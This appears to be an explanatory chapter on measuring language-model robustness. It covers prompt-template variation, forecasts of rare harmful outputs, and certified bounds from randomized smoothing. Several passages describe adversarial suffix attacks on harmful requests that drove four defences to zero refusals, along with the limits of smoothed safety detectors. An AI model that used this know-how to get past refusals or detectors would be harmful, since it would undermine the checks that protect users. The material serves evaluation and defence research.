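For text models, a tester can treat the prompt's wording as the random perturbation. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimate how a model's benchmark score varies over a large pool of prompt templates. They suggest reading the median as typical performance, the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile as what a user without that expertise might get.

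Calculating these quantiles exactly is expensive. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so 100 templates would require 1.4 million answers. Their method, PromptEval, collects a small sample of answers, spread evenly over templates and questions, and predicts the rest with a formula from the theory of school examinations:

P(right answer) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(t − d))

Here t is the helpfulness of the template and d is the difficulty of the question, both estimated from the sample. With t = 1, the model has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question with d = 0 and a 27% chance with d = 2. PromptEval estimates each template's score from the observed and predicted answers, then sorts the scores to find the quantiles.

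On MMLU, Maia Polo and colleagues report accurate estimates for 100 templates from only as many answers as it takes to run the benchmark twice with a single template. The median was easy to estimate, but extreme quantiles usually needed more answers. This makes robustness harder to measure, because it depends mainly on the low quantiles.

They also ran the full set of templates on 15 open-weight models. Within a single MMLU subject, the best and worst templates were typically about 10 percentage points apart. The differences were smaller when averaged over all 57 subjects, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked first with every template. A user who asks only about law or chemistry may therefore notice an effect of wording that doesn't show up in the overall score.

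PromptEval averages over questions before it compares templates, so its 0% quantile is worst-prompt accuracy rather than worst-case accuracy. Its formula also assumes that a helpful template helps with every question. This assumption may be adequate for estimating average scores, but the formula can't predict that a particular wording will make a model fail a particular question.

The quantiles also depend on which templates are in the pool. Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a suitable pool becomes the main difficulty once testers stop relying on a single prompt. Their MMLU templates varied formatting features such as dashes and colons. The 5% quantile over such a pool measures performance under unlucky formatting, which is a poor estimate of performance on what an inexperienced user would type.

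### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Suppose a model fails on 1 query in 10,000. A test of 1,000 random queries has a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of finding no failures. After release, a million queries would produce about 100 failures.

A test without failures still limits how high the failure rate p can plausibly be. If p were so high that n queries had only a 5% chance of producing no failures, then:

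(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n independent queries without a failure. For 1,000 queries the bound is 0.3%, which still allows 3,000 failures in a million. To support a claim of at most 1 failure in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 queries without a failure.

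The rule also depends on the judge catching every failure. If the judge catches only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. A judge that wrongly rejects 1 good answer in 1,000 will raise about 30 false alarms in 30,000 queries, and someone will have to check each one.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to extract more information from a small test. They estimate how likely each query was to produce an unwanted behaviour, its "elicitation probability", rather than recording only whether it did. Two models may both pass a test of 1,000 queries even though one came much closer to failing.

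Low probabilities also add up over many queries. If pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i, the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once is:

Aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

For 1,000 queries with a probability of 0.001 each, the aggregate risk is 63%, although no single query is likely to cause a failure.

To forecast the risk in a larger set of queries, Jones and colleagues look at the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extend their trend. They assume that the logarithm of the highest probability follows a power law in the number of queries. These made-up values follow such a law:

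| Number of queries | Typical highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 million |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 |

Each tenfold increase in queries halves the number of zeros. A tester who had seen only the values up to 1,000 queries could predict the last value, even though a test of that size would probably have produced no failures.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried this on the company's 2024 models. They forecast harmful answers that the models should refuse to give, and undesirable choices in multiple-choice scenarios. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast what would happen over larger numbers, mostly 10,000 to 90,000. For harmful answers, the forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared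 with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high because they give developers false confidence.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, but without a method like this, a test with no recorded failures provides no forecast. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful output, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same answer. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers and looked for a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5. Applying the method to billions of queries would mean extending the trend much further than they could check.

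### The choice of distribution

A probability of failure always depends on the distribution of inputs. Suppose a homework helper fails on 1% of questions with swapped letters and 20% of questions with a missing word. If 90% of the perturbed questions have swapped letters and 10% have a missing word, the failure rate is 2.9%. If the two mistakes are equally common, it is 10.5%. A provider could therefore improve the published figure without changing the model, by picking an easier mix. In *PRBench*, for example, the ordinary network in the table above had a mean PR under heavier noise of 47% with one standard type of random noise, but about 30% with two others at the same nominal strength.

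Defenders of the definition can reply that every average has this problem. A PDR calculated from equal numbers of typos and paraphrases gives the two equal weight, whether or not the tester says so. Probabilistic robustness at least requires the tester to state the distribution, so others can compare it with real messages. If the right mix is uncertain, the tester can report the failure rate for each kind of mistake and let readers apply their own weights.

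This reply doesn't answer the objection that attackers don't choose inputs at random. The noise-trained network in *PRBench* kept 99.1% of its correct answers under light random noise and almost none under a strong attack. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and they don't study attackers who adapt to the model.

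A developer can estimate the risk from attackers who repeat known tricks by sampling from a collection of those tricks. Even a very low failure rate on that sample does not guarantee robustness against attackers who adapt; a guarantee would require a certified bound.

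## What does a certified bound guarantee about a text model?

A certified bound comes from a mathematical proof, so it covers every perturbation in the set, including those that nobody has tried.

The bound is usually a certified radius, the largest number of changes to a single input, such as word substitutions, for which a proof guarantees that the system's answer stays the same. If a filter labels a message as spam with a certified radius of 2, no sender can get that message through by replacing one or two of its words. A radius of 0 means only that the proof doesn't cover even one change, and the answer may still be robust.

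To summarise a whole test, researchers count the questions that the system answers correctly and with a large enough radius:

Certified accuracy at r = share of questions answered correctly with a certified radius of at least r

As long as the allowed changes don't alter the right answer, each of these questions stays right under all of them. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. Testing gives an upper bound, so the true value lies between the two:

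Certified accuracy ≤ true worst-case accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy found by testing

Suppose a system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. A search over two-word substitutions breaks 20 of those answers, and a proof shows that no such substitution can break 55 of the others. The worst-case accuracy is then between 55% and 70%, because the remaining 15 answers have been neither broken nor proven safe.

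### From noisy images to hidden words

Most certificates for large models rely on randomized smoothing, in which software runs a model on many randomly altered copies of an input and returns the most common answer. The method comes from image recognition. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, summarise the central result, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019:

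R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

The certified radius is R = σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the strength of the random noise added to the pixels and p is the probability that the model gives the majority answer on a noisy copy. The function Φ⁻¹ converts that probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, so no change to the image smaller than 0.64 can alter the majority answer, where the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The guarantee holds because a small change to the image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, and so barely changes how often the model gives each answer.

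Nobody can add 0.3 to the word "boiler", but software can hide words. Suppose it keeps each word with probability q and replaces the rest with blanks, and that someone has substituted r words in the text. If all r substituted words happen to fall under blanks, the model receives exactly what it would have received from the original text, and the substitutions can't affect its answer. This happens with probability (1 − q)^r. Only the remaining cases can produce a different answer, which limits how far p can fall:

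Largest possible fall in p = 1 − (1 − q)^r

With two possible answers, the majority answer survives if p is still above 0.5 after the largest possible fall:

p > 0.5 + 1 − (1 − q)^r

These are the values when the software keeps one word in ten (q = 0.1):

| Words substituted | Chance that all are hidden | Largest fall in p | p must be above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
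| 4 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 1.02 |

A probability can't be above 1, so this bound can't certify seven substitutions, even for a model that gives the same answer to every copy. With more than two possible answers, the leading answer could lose votes to the runner-up, so its lead must be more than twice the largest fall.

The bound is pessimistic because it allows for a model that changes its answer whenever even one substituted word is visible. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) derives the same bound and proves that no method can guarantee more from p alone. A better guarantee would need more information about the model, such as its behavior on several related inputs.

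Hiding more words allows a larger radius. Keeping one word in 20 instead of one in 10 raises the limit from 6 substitutions to 13, while keeping half the words certifies nothing. But the model still has to answer from the words that remain. The pencil problem has 23 words, so at q = 0.1 the model would see two or three of them on average, and all three numbers would be visible in only one copy out of 1,000. A long film review full of praise is much easier to classify from a few words. Smoothing by hiding words therefore suits tasks in which many words point to the same answer.

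### How sampling limits the certainty

A 200-word text has 2²⁰⁰ possible patterns of blanks, so nobody can calculate p exactly. Testers estimate p from a random sample of copies and, to be cautious, use the lower confidence limit instead of the observed share.

Suppose the model gives the majority answer on 880 of 1,000 copies, a share of 0.88. The 95% lower limit is about 0.86, which is above the 0.84 needed for four substitutions, so the certified radius is 4. With 100 copies and the same share, the lower limit would be about 0.81 and the radius would fall to 3. Even if all 1,000 answers were identical, the lower limit would be only 0.997.

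The resulting guarantee covers every substitution of up to r words, including the worst one, but it has a 5% chance of resting on an unlucky sample of the blanks that the testers drew. In probabilistic robustness, the chance instead concerns which perturbation a user happens to write.

The confidence level usually applies to one input at a time. Chen and colleagues certify 50 requests at 99% confidence each, and they don't claim 99% confidence for all 50 together. If each guarantee had a full 1% chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong guarantee among the 50 would be 39%.

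The proof also applies to the majority vote over all possible patterns of blanks. In practice, a system takes the vote over a limited number of copies, so it can return the other answer by chance when the vote is close. Many implementations avoid this by returning no answer when the two leading answers are nearly tied.

### Certificates for edits and synonyms

A blank takes the place of a word, so the calculation above covers substitutions but not inserted or missing words. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes words at random instead of hiding them. Two texts that differ by one extra word can then shrink to the same shorter text, so their sets of copies overlap, as the proof requires. The radius is a number of edits, each of which inserts, deletes or substitutes one word. A misspelled word counts as one substitution, so a radius of 2 covers misspellings of any two words.

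Earlier methods of this kind deleted the same share of words from every text. Huang and colleagues delete a larger share from longer texts, which can usually spare more. In their main experiments, they deleted at least 90% of the words and used RoBERTa, an older and fairly small language model, as the classifier:

| Task | Average length in words | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Average certified radius |
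|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, five levels of sentiment | 134 | 69.3% | 57.0% | 0.99 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 231 | 93.5% | 88.0% | 2.86 |
| Spam detection | 228 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 6.25 |
| Detection of unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 97.9% | 5.65 |

The averages count every wrong answer as a radius of 0. Spam messages and film reviews are about equally long, but the average radius for spam is more than twice as large, perhaps because more parts of a spam message show that it is spam. A second version of the method, which tunes the deletion rate for texts of different lengths, raised the average radius for spam to 12.35 and lowered accuracy to 96.9%.

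Each certificate holds with 95% confidence. Computing one required 5,000 runs of the classifier, which together took 2 to 4 seconds per text. The same number of runs would take far longer on a large language model.

Huang and colleagues also report how many different texts each certificate covers. Substituting up to two words in a 231-word review, with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, allows about 66 trillion versions. A proof has the advantage of covering all of them, which no test could do. But every version shares at least 229 words with the original, so the count is a poor measure of how different the texts can be.

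Large language models handle complete sentences better than fragments, so *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaces hidden words with similar ones instead of leaving blanks. A language model first shortens the text to its most important words. The software makes copies of the result, replaces random words in each, and keeps only the largest group of copies with similar meanings. A second model then answers each remaining copy, and the majority answer becomes the final one.

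With ChatGPT-3.5 and 1,000 copies per text, the average radius was 1.58 words for single-sentence film reviews, 3.51 for news articles and 1.16 for school mathematics problems. An older method that leaves the blanks in place reached 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80. Making the copies took roughly a seventh as long as with an earlier method in which a language model filled the blanks.

These radii are closer to estimates than to proven limits. Wang and colleagues multiply the largest possible fall in p by a factor γ, which would have to be 1 if nothing were known about the model. They set γ approximately equal to p, assuming that the model's answer is nearly independent of whether the words at the changed positions are visible. That assumption is weakest for the words that most affect the answer, which an attacker would change first.

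The proof also requires that a hidden word does not influence the copy, but in the paper's example, each hidden word is replaced with a synonym. If someone changes "good" to "awful", the replacement may change from "fine" to "terrible", which gives the model information about the hidden word. The radius applies to the shortened text rather than the full text. A single substitution in the full text could affect which words the first model selects, and so change several words of the shortened text.

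### Tested and proven limits side by side

Chen and colleagues evaluate the same defences with both a certified bound and a tested score. They use 50 harmful requests that a chat model should refuse, and let an attacker add 20 tokens to each. The tested score is the share of requests that the model still refuses.

A test can greatly overstate how robust a defence is. On Llama-3-8B, four deterministic defences kept refusals at 98% to 100% when the attacker had prepared the added text against the undefended model, but refusals fell to 0% for all four when the attacker could work against the complete system. The first result was a valid upper bound on the refusal rate under attack, but it was nearly 100 percentage points too high.

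For defences that alter the request at random, the same kind of attack left refusals at 64% to 82%. Chen and colleagues consider these figures much too high as well, because randomness makes it hard for a search program to tell whether it is making progress. They therefore calculate certified radii too, for a safety detector, which is a language model with instructions to label requests as safe or unsafe:

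| Random change to the request | Tested: requests still refused | Proven: average radius of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding tokens | 80% | 1.82 tokens |
| Replacing tokens | 82% | 1.54 tokens |
| Replacing characters | 64% | 3.16 characters |

All the figures are for Llama-3-8B. Chen and colleagues warn that the two kinds of result are "not directly comparable". The tested scores concern a chat model's replies and the proven radii concern a detector's labels, so the two columns aren't upper and lower bounds on the same quantity, as tested and certified accuracy are. Still, the proofs cover much smaller changes than the tests, about two tokens compared with 20 added tokens. In an easier setting, where the first ten tokens stay fixed and extra padding follows the request, the average radius with hidden tokens was 6.57, still far below 20.

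Even a radius of about two depends on an unusual voting rule. These detectors hide only one token in ten, so by the formula above, a majority vote could certify a single substitution only if p were above 0.5 + 1 − 0.1 = 1.4, which is impossible. Chen and colleagues instead have the smoothed detector flag a request if at least 0.0046% of its copies (about 1 in 22,000) look unsafe. Certifying two substitutions then requires p to be above about 0.99, which the detector often reaches on harmful requests. When they raised the threshold to 10%, the average radius fell to zero.

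A detector that reacts to one copy in 22,000 could easily flag harmless requests. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold by running the detector on a set of harmless prompts, with 100,000 copies of each. If it flags none of a prompt's copies, the true rate for that prompt is below 1 in 22,000 with 99% confidence. But they used the same prompts to choose the threshold and to check it, and they accept that this doesn't establish a false-alarm rate for other prompts.

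Certifying a text model also takes much more computation than certifying a small classifier. Each certificate used a million copies of the request, and all the experiments together took about two weeks on eight graphics processors. Recalculating with 100,000 copies left the average radius unchanged in the configurations Chen and colleagues examined, while using 10,000 copies lowered it from about 1.6 to 1.4.

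### Certifying generated text

Free-text answers are rarely identical, so in a vote over whole answers, nearly every answer would get a single vote. The usual solution is to certify a yes-or-no property of the text instead, such as whether the medical assistant's answer gives the right dose.

Seferis and colleagues apply this idea to models that read an image and a written question and reply in text. They add random noise to copies of the image, collect a reply for each copy, and have a second model judge each reply as harmful or harmless. With only two possible verdicts, the formula of Cohen and colleagues gives a radius within which the majority verdict can't change. For replies that don't reduce to yes or no, Seferis and colleagues group the replies by meaning and return one from the largest group. The written question stays the same, so the certificate doesn't cover typos or paraphrases.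 They leave changes to characters and words for future work.

The judge can make mistakes, so Seferis and colleagues correct for its error rate ε:

p = (share judged harmless − ε) ÷ (1 − 2ε)

If the judge passes 90% of replies and is wrong 5% of the time, the corrected share p is 0.85/0.90 = 0.94. The correction raises this estimate because random errors move any share towards one half. The paper concludes that a tester who knows only that the judge is wrong less than half the time can safely use the uncorrected share.

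That conclusion assumes that the judge is equally likely to err in both directions. Suppose it passes every harmless reply but also passes half of the harmful ones. If 80% of the replies are harmless, it will pass 90%, so the uncorrected share is too high even though the judge's overall error rate is only 10%. With σ = 0.5, the calculated radius would be 0.64, but the true value of p supports only 0.42. A tester therefore needs separate error rates for harmful and harmless replies.

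Chen and colleagues describe the same construction for changes to a written prompt. The judge could check for safe content, working code or a correct calculation, but in practice their bound is too weak to make such guarantees useful. A threshold of 1 in 22,000 can make sense for an alarm, but a guarantee that a letter is safe with a probability of at least 1 in 22,000 is worthless. They therefore certify a detector that reads the request, not the model that writes the reply.

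Domain certification, which Emde and colleagues proposed in 2025, drops the radius altogether. It aims to bound the probability of off-topic output for any prompt, however different from the prompts that the developer expected. A filter that compares two models can provide a bound of this kind. Suppose a tax adviser's chatbot writes answer y to prompt x with probability L(y | x). A second model, trained only on texts about tax, never sees the prompt and gives the same answer a probability of G(y). The filter releases the answer only if L(y | x) is at most c × G(y), where c is a fixed number, and otherwise the system refuses to reply. Then, for every prompt:

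P(the system gives answer y) ≤ c × G(y)

The system never releases y when L(y | x) is above the limit, and when it is below, the chatbot was already unlikely enough to write y to satisfy the bound. The right-hand side of the bound doesn't include the prompt, so no prompt can raise it.

For example, suppose the tax model gives a useful 50-token answer a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ and a soup recipe of the same length 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The chatbot, which has seen the prompt, gives the useful answer a probability of 10⁻⁵. With c = 10⁶⁰, the filter releases the useful answer and limits the recipe to a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, whatever the user types. But there are far more than 10⁴⁰ possible off-topic texts of that length, so a tiny limit on each doesn't guarantee that their total probability is small. The bound also depends on the tax model giving low probabilities to off-topic text, including kinds that nobody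 thought to check. It doesn't protect against wrong answers about tax.

### What the proof leaves out

A certificate from smoothing applies to the smoothed system, not to the model inside it. A company that certifies a smoothed filter but then runs the original model once per message has no guarantee. It could deploy the smoothed version instead, even with a commercial model whose internals are secret, because smoothing needs only the model's answers. But this may take too much computation. Huang and colleagues' classifiers need a few seconds per text, and a detector with Chen and colleagues' threshold might need about 100,000 runs to clear one harmless request.

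A paraphrase also changes much more than a few words. Turning the clean pencil problem into its paraphrase takes 17 word edits, ignoring punctuation, while the largest average radius in the table for AdaptDel is 6.25, for texts about ten times as long. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance only approximates similarity of meaning. Chen and colleagues don't cover inserted or deleted tokens, or long prompts that disguise a harmful request in natural language. Defenders can fairly reply that small edits matter in their own right, and a radius of 2 guarantees that misspelling any two words won't change the model's prediction, even if an attacker chose the misspellings carefully.

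Smoothing can make a system less accurate, but it doesn't always. Heavy deletion, which removed at least 95% of the words, lowered accuracy on the five-level Yelp reviews from 69.3% to 48.4%, with an average radius of 1.41. On spam, heavy deletion barely reduced accuracy. On film reviews, deleting at least half of the words gave an accuracy of 94.6%, slightly above the unsmoothed model's 93.5%, but the average radius was only 0.34. A developer can therefore choose how much to delete, and reporting certified accuracy beside clean accuracy lets others see the trade-off.

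A wrong answer can also have a large radius. Certified accuracy leaves out questions that the system gets wrong in their original form, but it doesn't help if the allowed changes alter the right answer, as changing 4 boxes to 5 does in the pencil problem. The certificate then guarantees a mistake. CluCERT's average radius of 1.16 on mathematics problems makes sense only if the substitutions are true synonyms, but its formal definition allows any word to replace any other.

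Chen and colleagues met the same difficulty with harmful requests. They estimated by hand how many tokens someone could change in each request and be certain that it remained harmful, and the average was 2.12. When GPT-4o filled in the hidden tokens before the Llama detector processed the request, the average certified radius rose to 2.76. GPT-4o can reconstruct a harmful request from context even after someone has changed the words that made it harmful, so the detector may keep flagging requests that are no longer harmful. In the setting with padding, hiding every token after the first ten gives an infinite radius, because later tokens cannot affect the label. Adding "do not answer this" to the end of a request might make it harmless, but those words would be hidden from the system.
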